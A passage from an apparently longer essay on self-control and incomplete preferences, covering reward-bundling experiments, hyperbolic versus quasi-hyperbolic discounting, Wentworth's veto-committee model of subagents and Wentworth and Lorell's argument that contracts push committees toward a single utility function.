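A better test than precommitment is whether people become more patient when one decision covers a series of rewards. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this with students in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment each student preferred to a larger, later one, so every student began with a slight preference for the early money. Some students then made five separate choices several days apart, while others decided at the start for all five. Far more students waited for the larger payments when they decided for all five at once, and the same happened with slices of pizza.

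Rats show the bundling effect too, so it doesn't depend on culture or on guessing what the experimenter wants. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, let eight rats choose between a smaller amount of sugar water immediately and a larger amount after a delay. Each press delivered the chosen amount once in one condition and three times in a row in the other, bundled condition. When the two options were almost equally attractive, the rats chose the delayed one more often in the bundled condition. Stein, Smits and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards*, compared bundles of one, three and nine rewards and found that larger bundles made rats more patient.

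These results count against exponential discounting, in which bundling makes no difference, but quasi-hyperbolic discounting also predicts a bundling effect. With β at 0.45 and δ at 1, Rosa values three smaller rewards at 50 + 22.50 + 22.50 = £95 and three larger ones at £135, so she waits. Ainslie says that the effect is weak in this model, which is true if δ is low, as in his example of rewards ten days apart, where nine further rewards added almost nothing to the first. It is much stronger when δ is close to 1, as economists usually assume. Ainslie replies that nobody is born so patient about distant rewards, so a model that starts with such patience assumes part of what it should explain. He may well be right, but an experimenter whose subjects are adults still needs another way to tell the models apart.

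Stein and Madden (2021) varied the size of the bundle in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, then the largest study of bundling. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each person was roughly indifferent. They then split both sums into three or nine instalments, separated by that same delay, and adjusted it again. Earlier human experiments had increased the total money at stake when they bundled rewards. This could have made people more patient by itself, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden avoided this by keeping the totals fixed.

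The table gives the average delay, in days, that people would accept for each payment. The predictions are calculated from the average for a single payment. For the quasi-hyperbolic curve, a β of about 0.66 makes the prediction for three payments match what people did.

| | One payment | Three payments | Nine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 266 | 443 | 715 |
| Exponential | 266 | 266 | 266 |
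| Quasi-hyperbolic | 266 | 443 | 480 |
| Hyperbolic | 266 | 407 | 653 |

The quasi-hyperbolic curve predicts that most of the increase in patience comes from the first few payments, but people's patience kept rising with further payments, much as the hyperbola predicts. I would treat this as only a hint in favour of the hyperbola, because the money was imaginary, people varied a lot, and Stein and Madden did not test the quasi-hyperbolic curve themselves. Their results did not differ significantly from the hyperbolic prediction, but the match was not close enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence.

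### Does a choice work as a precedent?

Bundling experiments show that hyperbolic discounters could gain from a truce with their future selves, but not that they make one. When one decision fixes nine payments, the person doesn't have to trust herself to choose the same way the next eight times. Rats also become more patient in such experiments, presumably without making predictions about their own characters.

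Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing the truce with a third group of students, who chose freely each week but were told that their current choice was the best indication of their later ones. These students waited more often than students who were told nothing, though less often than those who had to choose for the whole series at once. However, Stein and Madden point out that the effect of being told this was statistically significant for pizza but not for money. This weakens the study as evidence that a precedent alone, with no craving involved, makes people patient.

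Hofmeyr and colleagues used the same three conditions with students, half of whom smoked. The experimenters found the smallest payment in one day that each student would prefer to a fixed larger payment in ten days. They then said they would offer this choice, for real money, four to six times at two-week intervals, and they offered it four times. Smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series, and also when they were only told that their first choice would predict the rest. Non-smokers did not. Ainslie suggests that the non-smokers may already have been controlling their impulses. This is possible, but if only the non-smokers had become more patient, one could have explained that too, by saying that smokers had lost faith in their own resolutions.

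The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* lists only four bundling experiments, three of which found that bundling reduced discounting. The human results come from short series and fairly small rewards, and Ainslie himself calls them "not dramatic". A simpler explanation for the effect of the suggestion is that a student who hears that her choice will predict all the others may guess that the experimenter hopes she will be sensible, and choose accordingly.

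Seeing a choice as part of a series may even weaken self-control. Some consumer researchers have proposed that a person who expects to eat a healthy breakfast tomorrow will feel freer to eat a tasty one today. Ainslie's theory can accommodate this too. A person who regards tomorrow's good behaviour as settled is like the smoker whom the angel assured of never smoking again. A reminder of future choices should therefore make someone more or less patient depending on whether she thinks those choices are in doubt, which an experiment would have to measure separately.

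One experiment tried to measure people's self-predictions. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann had 200 adults perform long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Two days before each task, the participants said how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would really do. Before the first task, they also said how far they expected to revise these figures for the second. If people treat today's behaviour as evidence about next week's, they should expect to learn from the first task. The participants showed little sign of this. Ainslie answers that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the experiment provides little evidence for or against his theory. He knew of no other experiment that had tried to measure self-prediction.

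Relapse provides some further evidence. After a lapse, people who have been abstaining often report that their confidence in resisting the next temptation suddenly collapses. This could be a chemical effect of the drug, but in a 1977 experiment by Maisto and colleagues, craving depended on whether people believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. That makes a purely chemical explanation less plausible. The belief might still produce craving in some other way, for example by reminding people of what usually follows a drink.

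### Separate valuation systems in the brain

The planner and the doer would look more like literal members of a person if each had its own valuation system in the brain. In 2004, McClure and colleagues reported imaging results that seemed to show this. The areas that responded only to imminent rewards looked like the source of β, and those that responded at every delay looked like the source of δ.

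Kable and Glimcher disputed this in 2007. According to Ainslie, their study and a later one by Pine and colleagues found that all the brain's valuation areas respond to delayed rewards and discount them at the same rate. The earlier result may have arisen because most people value immediate money more than the same sum later, so an area that tracks overall value will respond most strongly to immediate money. Researchers could easily mistake such an area for one that responds only to immediate rewards.

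If Kable and Glimcher are right, the case for a separate impatient valuation system loses its best evidence. Their finding fits Ainslie's theory, which requires all rewards to compete on one scale, but it would fit a model of a single quasi-hyperbolic discounter equally well.

Other experiments suggest that the brain can restrain a choice without changing how much it values the options. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front and side of the brain, becomes more active when people resist temptation. People chose larger, later rewards more often when experimenters stimulated this area with magnetic pulses, and smaller, sooner ones more often when the pulses disrupted it. In both cases, how much they valued the rewards stayed the same. This gives planner-doer models some support, but an area that holds back an impulse need not have goals of its own.

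Ainslie now distinguishes two kinds of willpower. Suppression means turning attention away from a temptation or reducing its appeal, and he thinks the prefrontal area does this. Resolve means refusing because of what the choice puts at stake, which is the bargaining described earlier. He predicts that successful resolve should reduce the need for suppression, so the prefrontal area should be less active. Crockett and colleagues found that it was less active when men committed in advance to waiting a few seconds for a more attractive erotic image. But commitment had removed the tempting option, so the men no longer had to resist it, and the prediction about resolve remains to be tested.

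### Delay and date

Suppose that on 1 June Rosa prefers £50 today to £100 on 4 June, but prefers £100 on 14 June to £50 on 11 June. Predicting from these choices that she will switch to the £50 on 11 June assumes that she will feel about immediate money then as she did on 1 June. Testing that assumption requires asking her again on 11 June.

Economists distinguish three properties. Rosa's preferences are stationary if her two answers on 1 June agree. They are time-invariant if she would answer "£50 now or £100 in three days?" the same way on both dates. They are time-consistent if on 11 June she still wants what she had planned for that day. Any two of these properties imply the third, but each can hold alone. Rosa might want the £50 on 1 June only because her rent is due. If she has been paid by 11 June, she may then be happy to wait as planned, even though her first two answers disagreed.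 Or she might be patient in both answers on 1 June and then take the £50 on 11 June because her car has broken down.

An experiment in which people answer all the questions on one day can test only whether their preferences are stationary. In 2015 the economist Yoram Halevy followed the same people over time, which let him distinguish preferences that depend on delay from preferences that change with the date.

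This distinction matters for claims of drift. If Rosa's choices depend only on delay, she has the same discount curve on 11 June as on 1 June. Her short-range interest wins whenever a reward is close, and she can foresee this and make a rule about it. She may break her plan even though the balance between her interests hasn't changed. If she answers the same question differently on the two dates, something has changed, but it may be her bank balance or her mood. Only a change in the influence of her interests could be unagreed drift, and her choices alone don't show which change occurred. Kirby and Herrnstein's 90 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people's goals drift.

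### Effort and the remaining objections

The dual-self model and Ainslie's theory disagree most clearly about effort. Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath have no urge to smoke that day, although they have strong urges on other days. Flight attendants who never smoke during flights report the same. If resisting a cigarette always took effort in proportion to its appeal, a whole day without one should be exhausting. The observant smokers are the better example because they could smoke if they chose to. A defender of the dual-self model could reply that a forbidden cigarette holds little appeal for a devout person, so resisting it takes little effort.

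The evidence is weaker for the stock of willpower in Fudenberg and Levine's 2010 version. The idea draws on experiments in which people who had just worked at an unpleasant task gave up sooner on another, as if their willpower had run down. Later work found that just expecting an unpleasant task has the same effect, which exhaustion can't explain. When other researchers repeated the original experiments with corrections for bias, the effect was small or absent, though some dispute about methods continues. The 2006 version assumes only that resisting temptation takes effort, so these results don't count against it.

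In *Resolve is always effortful*, the philosophers Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept Ainslie's distinction between suppression and resolve but argue that resolve always takes effort. They say the apparently effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier uses of resolve. Ainslie had argued that such habits still depend on the bargain. Someone who always dresses in the same order can change the order one morning and lose nothing, but someone who runs every evening may find that a few unexcused absences end the habit, however many times she has run before. The contrast is plausible, and an experimenter could test it by comparing the effects of excused and unexcused absences. Until someone does, the disagreement is partly about whether to call a settled bargain an act of will.

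In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, Ross (2021) makes the more basic objection that Ainslie starts from the wrong problem. He argues that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight, because animals seldom face choices that differ only in when they will eat. In Ross's view, much human self-control concerns uncertainty, which people learn to handle with methods their culture has developed for measuring risk.

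*Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes three animal experiments in which the larger, later option provided three times as much food as the smaller, sooner one, yet rats chose it only 20 percent of the time on average and pigeons only 3 percent. The animals' choices depended almost entirely on the wait before the food and hardly at all on the wait after it. An animal that ignores the second wait will look impulsive in a laboratory, where the experimenter fixes the time between trials, even if the same habit serves it well when foraging. People also made better choices in a foraging task than in the standard one. The standard task may therefore exaggerate how impulsive animals and people are elsewhere, although this would not by itself explain why preferences reverse.

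In his *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie noted that none of the 26 commentators seemed to deny hyperbolic discounting. But some thought other models would predict the same behaviour just as well, including those that treat delay as a kind of risk and those with separate "hot" and "cold" systems. I think this is the most serious objection, because most of the evidence for his theory concerns the discount curve and not the use of choices as precedents. The experiments that directly changed people's beliefs about what their present choice predicted have produced modest and uneven effects.

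The commentary *Willpower is overrated* cites studies of daily life that disagree about how often people succeed in resisting temptation. In one, people succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts. This means that internal bargaining, if it happens, is often not enough to keep a person's choices stable, which is consistent with a theory that expects truces to collapse.

The experiments are good evidence that a person's preferences can conflict at different times even if her discount curve stays the same. They are weaker evidence that she treats her own choices as precedents, and they don't show that the conflict is between anything more than the same person at different moments. A stronger test would vary what people believe about their future choices, use real money, run for several months, and check whether people's answers to the same question changed with the date.

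## Unanimous committees and incomplete preferences

Ainslie's selves take turns in command, whereas the members of a committee all take part in every choice. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considered committees in which every member can veto a change. He argued that such a committee has incomplete preferences, yet nobody can lead it round a losing cycle like the stamp collector's. He also argued the converse, that if an agent's preferences contain no cycle, some committee of this kind would make the same choices.

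### A committee orders pizza

In his first example, one member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. With the pepperoni fan's utility written first, the four possible pizzas are worth

- cheese: (0, 0)
- pepperoni: (1, 0)
- mushroom: (0, 1)
- both toppings: (1, 1)

The committee has one pizza and considers swaps, and each member vetoes any swap that would lower her utility. The committee will swap plain cheese for any other pizza, and any other pizza for the one with both toppings. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the pepperoni fan's utility would drop from 1 to 0, and it won't make the reverse swap either.

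This is a preferential gap, because the pepperoni fan would still not accept the mushroom pizza if it came with a free drink worth 0.1 to each member.

Now suppose a trader offers a series of swaps, each for a small fee, that ends with the pizza the committee started with. The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers no member's utility, so no series of accepted swaps can leave a member worse off. But having the same pizza and less money is worse for everyone, so some member must veto at least one swap. This holds for any number of members and swaps.

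The committee is protected by its rule of keeping what it has when its members disagree, and the gap in its preferences would not be enough without that rule. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, describes an agent who chooses freely between unranked options. Such an agent might swap a mushroom pizza for pepperoni, pay ten cents for extra cheese, and then swap back to mushroom. It never accepts anything it likes less than what it has at the time, but it ends up ten cents poorer and may do the same again. Bales and his co-authors suggest that an agent who makes plans, or who takes its past choices into account, might avoid this loss. The veto committee avoids it by refusing the first swap.

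The rule is less helpful when the status quo is the worst option. In another of their examples, a flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father, and you have time to save only one. A committee with one member devoted to each parent would agree that doing nothing is worse than either rescue, but its vetoes would not determine whom to save.

### How many members it takes

Wentworth's converse claim rests on a theorem that Dushnik and Miller proved in *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941). A partial order is a strict ranking that is transitive and ranks nothing above itself, but may leave some pairs unranked. A linear order is a partial order that ranks every pair. Dushnik and Miller showed that every partial order is the intersection of some collection of linear orders, which means that A ranks above B in the partial order exactly when A ranks above B in all of the linear ones.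 With finitely many options, a finite collection is enough. The order dimension is the smallest number of linear orders needed.

The proof uses the fact that, for any two unranked options, the partial order can be extended to one linear order that ranks the first above the second and another that does the reverse. Doing this for every unranked pair gives a collection of linear orders. They all agree with the original rankings, and for every unranked pair at least two of them disagree. To turn the collection into a committee, assign each linear order to one member and let her utility for each option be its position in that order, counting up from the worst.

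The pizza example needs only two orders, (cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both) and (cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both). A single order would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom, which the committee doesn't do, so the order dimension is 2. Unlike the members Wentworth described, each member now has a slight preference about the other's topping, but the committee's ranking is the same.

More toppings can require more members. An example from Dushnik and Miller can be restated with three toppings and six pizzas, one for each topping and one for each pair of toppings. The agent prefers a two-topping pizza to a one-topping pizza if it has the same topping plus another, and has no other preferences. The agent doesn't rank mushroom against pepperoni-and-olive, so some member must prefer mushroom. Likewise, some member must prefer pepperoni to mushroom-and-olive. If one member did both, she would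 prefer mushroom to pepperoni-and-olive, pepperoni-and-olive to pepperoni, pepperoni to mushroom-and-olive, and mushroom-and-olive to mushroom, so her preferences would be circular. The same is true for any two toppings, so each topping needs its own member. The argument also works with more toppings if each larger pizza has all but one of them, so no fixed number of members is enough for every agent.

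The order dimension is also never greater than the size of the largest set of options that are all unranked against one another, a limit that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* credits to Hiraguchi. An agent with a thousand options and only one unranked pair therefore needs two members.

The theorem requires transitivity, which is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. Wentworth gets transitivity by definition, because he counts an agent as preferring C to A whenever a chain of acceptable swaps leads from A to C. Someone might swap cheese for mushroom, and mushroom for both toppings, but refuse to swap cheese directly for both. These choices contain no cycle, but no veto committee could make them, because a committee that accepted the first two swaps would also accept the third. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely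 many members.

### Committees that choose between lotteries

The pizza committee's choices involve no risk, but the economist Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had already developed a theory of incomplete preferences for choices that do. He imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, and who prefers the lottery if those chances are reversed, but who can't say at what odds she would switch. A utility function can still give x a higher utility than y whenever she prefers x to y, but x may have the higher utility without her preferring it. Similarly, pepperoni could have a utility of 1 and mushroom 2, or the reverse, and neither choice of numbers would show that the committee's preferences don't rank the two. One of Aumann's theorems was false as he first stated it, but Aumann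 (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a whole set of utility functions to get a description that works in both directions. Call the set U. For any two lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

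Each function in U can be read as a committee member with a veto. The result assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy two other standard axioms of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if p is at least as good as q, this remains true when each is mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. Continuity requires that a ranking that holds for a sequence of lotteries also holds for the lottery they approach. The set of prizes must also be a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list satisfies. If the preferences are also complete, a single utility function is enough, as in the ordinary theory.

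In the pizza example, an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom is worth 0.5 to each member. The committee doesn't rank this gamble against getting either pizza for certain. But a 60 percent chance of both toppings and a 40 percent chance of cheese is worth 0.6 to each member, so the committee prefers that to the even chance.

These members agree about the probabilities, but members who may disagree about them are harder to model. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) found that dropping completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty gives a set of functions, only some of which must separate into a probability for each event and a utility for each prize. In the others, a prize's value may depend on which event occurs. Nau needed a stronger axiom to make every function in the set separable. Without it, some "members" may not have separable beliefs and goals. Wentworth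 left open whether his argument, which also covers preferences that depend on the past, extends to uncertainty.

A committee that has to decide even when unanimity gives no answer can add a second rule. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) describes a two-stage procedure in which a society first follows unanimity and, if that doesn't settle the choice, picks the option whose least favourable assessment is best. Under this second rule, pepperoni and mushroom tie, because each leaves one member with 0. The even chance between them beats both, because it gives each member 0.5. The procedure gives an answer in every case, but it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires a mixture of two tied options to tie with them.

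### The first offer and the hidden past

Suppose two committees have the same two members and both start with a cheese pizza. One is offered pepperoni first, accepts, and later turns down mushroom. The other is offered mushroom first, accepts, and later turns down pepperoni. This is history dependence, as with Ana and Ben's holidays, because nobody's tastes have changed and every member still has one veto.

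An observer who saw only the last refusal might conclude that the first committee prefers pepperoni. She could check by replacing its pepperoni with mushroom. A committee that preferred pepperoni would swap back, while a veto committee would keep the mushroom.

Whoever sets the order of the offers therefore has a lot of power. If the pepperoni fan always calls the pizzeria first, she will always get pepperoni, even though the rule treats both members alike. Her bargaining power comes from timing, as the warm boy's did.

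An agent's preferences can depend on its past. Wentworth describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. If the options are only cities, his preferences contradict each other. The contradiction disappears if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as separate states. He can't move directly from one of these to the other, so he never has to rank them. The variable that distinguishes them is hidden from anyone who sees only which city he is in.

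Wentworth's main example of a hidden variable is the distribution of wealth in a market. Suppose Asha keeps three quarters of her wealth in shares and the rest in bonds, while Bruno keeps a quarter in shares and the rest in bonds. With £100 each, they hold £100 of shares and £100 of bonds between them. Asha then wins £40 from Bruno in a bet on the weather, and prices stay the same. She has £140 and he has £60, so together they now hold £105 + £15 = £120 of shares and only £80 of bonds. A single investor with £200 and a unique best portfolio at those prices would hold the same portfolio before and after the bet, so no such investor can represent the pair.

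This doesn't happen in every market. If Asha and Bruno both kept half their wealth in shares, the bet would have no effect on their joint portfolio. Economists say that a market has a representative agent if a single investor's preferences would produce the market's behaviour, and Wentworth claims that markets in general don't have one.

The market resembles the pizza committee because each trader can refuse a trade that would make her worse off. Bruno would veto giving Asha £40, and Asha would veto giving it back, so the market has no preference between the two distributions of wealth. Unlike a committee member, a trader can veto only her own trades, but she has no reason to veto anyone else's as long as she doesn't care what the others own.

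But influence changes in only one of the two examples. The pizza committee's members remain equally powerful whichever topping comes first. In the market, wealth gives a trader bargaining power, so the bet gave Asha more influence. If both traders accepted the bet under rules they had agreed on, the change is an agreed shift. If Asha had stolen the £40 instead, the market's portfolio would have changed in the same way, but by unagreed drift. Someone who saw only prices and total holdings could not tell the bet from the theft.

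### When members join or leave

Suppose a vegetarian joins the pizza committee. She gives cheese and mushroom a utility of 1 and anything with pepperoni a utility of 0. The table shows which pizza the committee prefers in each pair.

| Pair | Two original members | With the vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni or cheese | Pepperoni | Unranked |
| Mushroom or cheese | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| Both or cheese | Both | Unranked |
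| Both or pepperoni | Both | Both |
| Both or mushroom | Both | Unranked |
| Pepperoni or mushroom | Unranked | Unranked |

The vegetarian removes three of the five rankings and adds none. If she leaves, all three return. In any veto committee, A ≽ B requires every member to find A at least as good as B, so a new member can remove such rankings but never add them, and a departing member can do only the reverse.

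The rule applies to ≽ but not always to strict preference. The two original members don't care about olives, so they are indifferent between plain cheese and cheese with olives. If an olive lover joins, the committee no longer ranks plain cheese as at least as good as cheese with olives. That removes half of the indifference and leaves a strict preference for cheese with olives.

A committee's strict preference for A over B can't reverse while any member who shares it remains, because she would veto the swap from A to B. This makes a veto committee's goals unusually stable. The preference can still reverse in stages. A committee consisting only of the pepperoni fan prefers pepperoni to mushroom. When the mushroom fan joins, the committee loses that preference and leaves the two unranked. If the pepperoni fan then leaves, the committee gains a preference for mushroom.

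The committee is protected from cycles of trades that lose money only while its membership stays fixed. The pepperoni fan might pay ten cents to swap mushroom for pepperoni before the mushroom fan joins. After the pepperoni fan has left, the mushroom fan might pay ten cents to swap back. The committee then has its original pizza again but is twenty cents poorer, although nobody accepted a swap against her own preferences.

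### Vetoes have no weights

In a coalition that adds up its members' utilities, one member can gradually gain influence as her weight rises. A veto committee has no weights, and multiplying all the pepperoni fan's utilities by 100 doesn't change which swaps she vetoes. Under a pure veto rule, a member either has a veto or doesn't, so the rule doesn't let influence shift gradually. Influence may still shift in other ways, for example if the pepperoni fan gets to choose which offers the committee considers first.

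Even a complete change of membership may not show in a committee's choices. Suppose a committee leaves A, B and C all unranked. Its members might rank them A-B-C and C-B-A, or A-C-B and B-C-A. These two committees have no member in common, but they behave identically in choices among the three options.

Lotteries would help an observer tell the two committees apart. If both members of the first committee value B halfway between A and C, they are indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. In the second committee, B is one member's favourite and the other's least favourite, so they disagree about whether B is better than that lottery. This is why the set of utility functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem is unique in a well-defined sense.

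That uniqueness doesn't extend to the number of members. Suppose the pizza committee gains a third member who values each pizza at the average of the other two members' utilities. She never objects to anything they both accept, so adding her doesn't change the committee's choices, even for lotteries. If the committee later removed her veto, nobody could tell from its choices. A change of power shows up in behaviour only if it alters which swaps are vetoed, and even then an observer may not be able to tell who gained or lost power.

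### Majority rule

A majority committee always reaches a decision between two options if it has an odd number of members and none of them is ever indifferent. But its decisions may form a cycle, as in the earlier example of three members with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it. Suppose A is a pepperoni pizza, B a mushroom one and C an olive one, and each swap costs ten cents. If the committee starts with pepperoni, the second and third members will vote to swap it for olive. The first and second will then vote to swap olive for mushroom, and the first and third to swap mushroom for pepperoni. The committee has now spent thirty cents to get back the pizza it started with, so all three members are worse off, even though each voted for two of the three swaps.

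If every member has a veto, the first member blocks the swap from pepperoni to olive, and at least one member blocks each of the other swaps among the three pizzas. The committee loses no money, but it can't trade away the pizza it started with. Switching from majority rule to unanimity makes the committee's preferences transitive but no longer complete.

A coalition with transitive preferences might need vetoes for a deeper reason. Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, relaxed one requirement by letting the collective ranking be incomplete, though still transitive. He showed that there must then be a group whose unanimous strict preferences society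 adopts, and that society leaves a pair of options unranked whenever two members of the group have opposite strict preferences over it. The group may include everyone, or only a few people. Arrow's framework ignores how strongly people feel, so this result doesn't rule out coalitions that add up weighted utilities.

### Is the committee only a representation?

The representation theorem guarantees that some veto committee fits any finite partial order, so finding one that fits Mira's choices shows only that her preferences are transitive. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) show in *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory* that a more general kind of coalition of utility functions can describe any preferences that satisfy independence and treat every prospect as at least as good as itself. The preferences may be incomplete, discontinuous or even circular.

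Wentworth's hypothesis about people goes beyond the theorem. He bets that an AI analysing a scan of a whole human brain would find something closer to several optimisers negotiating with each other than to a single one. One argument for this is that evolution can change the members of a veto committee without creating a losing cycle, while a random change to some other mechanism might well create one. Committees might therefore be easier for natural selection to improve. This is a reasonable conjecture about how brains evolved, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

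A mind's members probably don't need to be unanimous, either. A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that a majority or plurality of subagents might decide instead, and that people with poor self-control seem to have tugs-of-war between groups of subagents. Another reader replied that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision have to agree. That sounds more like a real mind, but the proof that nobody can exploit the committee requires the same members to have a veto at every step. Suppose the pepperoni fan alone controls swaps away from mushroom, and the mushroom fan alone controls swaps away from pepperoni. Together they will pay to swap back and forth until their money runs out. The reply also depends on some members being stronger than others, which pure vetoes can't express.

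Ainslie's successive selves are a better model than a veto committee with fixed members for the smoker who destroys his cigarettes and goes out to buy more three hours later. Some member of such a committee would have vetoed either destroying the cigarettes or buying more.

A defender of the committee could answer that the smoker's craving is a hidden variable, so he is in a different state when he buys the cigarettes than when he destroyed them. But if any difference between two occasions, even the date, can count as a difference of state, then no state ever recurs, nobody's choices ever contain a cycle, and a committee fits everyone. The explanation is informative only if an investigator can measure the hidden variable separately, as an accountant could measure Asha's and Bruno's wealth.

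The veto model is easier to justify for organisations with written rules. If a company launches a product only when its safety and finance departments both sign, anyone can find out who has a veto and when somebody loses it. But the two departments may prefer to trade favours across many products rather than block each other on each one. Wentworth himself later argued that the members of such committees often have reason to merge their preferences into a single utility function.

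## Whether committee members have reason to merge into one utility function

A veto committee can't lose money by trading in a circle, but it can miss a gain that every member would welcome. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, raised this objection with Wentworth, who accepted it and developed it with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that members can benefit from a contract in which they give up some of their vetoes, and that a committee that signs every such contract ends up choosing like a single agent with one utility function. If they are right, a committee's incomplete preferences should last only until its members negotiate.

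### Two vetoes and a contract

The committee in their example consists of the two authors, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The committee starts with a cheese pizza and receives three offers, each to swap its current pizza for a randomly chosen one. It accepts only if both members prefer the new pizza.

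Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. If the committee has mushroom and is offered anchovy, John vetoes the swap because his utility would fall from 2 to 1. If it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni, David vetoes because his would fall from 3 to 2. Yet the two swaps together would replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both members want.

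So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both members gain from the contract depends on which offers they expect. Suppose only one offer is left. With probability 0.2 the committee will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and with probability 0.6 it will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Under the contract, John loses 1 in the first case and gains 2 in the second, so he expects to gain 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. David gains 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so he expects to lose 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and won't sign.

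Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, but David rolls a die and gives up his only on a 1 or a 2. The probability of a swap from anchovy to pepperoni falls to 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which equals the probability of a swap from mushroom to anchovy. The committee is therefore exactly as likely to end up with anchovy as it was before. The only net effect is to move a probability of 0.2 from mushroom to pepperoni, and this raises each member's expected utility:

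- David: 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2
- John: 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2

The same method works for other offers, as long as both kinds of swap might come up. Raising the probability that John gives up his veto makes anchovy more likely, and raising the probability that David gives up his makes it less likely. The members can always set one of the two probabilities to 1 and lower the other until the effects on anchovy cancel out.

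The table below applies this to all three offers, assuming that each is equally likely to be any pizza except cheese. It shows the chance, out of 64, of ending up with each pizza, followed by the members' expected utilities.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Both give them up | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
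| John gives his up, David does so with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Here David would gain a little even without the die, but he does better with it and John does worse. Both want a contract but disagree about which one, and the argument doesn't settle that. The gains are also small, since randomising is worth only about 0.05 to each member on a scale from 0 to 4.

The contract also reduces history dependence. If both members give up their vetoes, a committee offered anchovy and pepperoni ends up with pepperoni, whichever comes first. The members' influence changes too, since David may lose a veto depending on a die roll, but he agreed to the roll before the first offer arrived.

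### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options where the agent prefers the second to the first but doesn't rank the third against either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are one example. The school's two offers to Mira and the orchestra's offer are another.

If a committee's preferences are strongly incomplete, a randomised contract can move some probability from the first option to the second and leave the third as likely as before. Every member gains, so the members have a reason to change the committee's preferences. If the contract they sign might still leave such a trio of options, they could improve it by adding a clause to deal with that trio. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable under contracts, so a committee that keeps strongly incomplete preferences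 must have failed to reach a bargain.

Preferences can be incomplete without being strongly incomplete. Suppose the pizzeria runs out of pepperoni. David and John still disagree about which of mushroom and anchovy is better, but they agree that both are better than cheese and worse than sausage. A utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom and anchovy, and 2 to sausage fits every choice the committee makes among these pizzas.

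The general proof sorts the options into groups within which the agent ranks no option against another. This is possible because if the agent ranks neither x against y nor y against z, it can't rank x against z, or the three would be a strongly incomplete trio. Now suppose the agent prefers x to some option t in another group. It must also rank every other member of x's group against t, again to avoid a strongly incomplete trio. It can't prefer t to any of them, because by transitivity it would then prefer x to a member of x's own group. So it prefers every member of x's group to t and, by the same reasoning, to every member of t's group. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and an option's utility is its group's position in that ranking.

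This utility function treats a gap as a tie, which works only for a particular menu. If the pizzeria starts offering mushroom pizza with a free drink, both members will prefer it to plain mushroom, but John will still veto anchovy and David will still veto the mushroom pizza with the drink. The preferences are then strongly incomplete. Any gap that remains after a small improvement to one option becomes strong once the improved option is on the menu, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to nearly all real gaps.

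The proof also covers only choices among guaranteed outcomes. Choosing among lotteries by expected utility requires further conditions, including independence. When a reader asked about this, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into independence much.

### What the contract takes for granted

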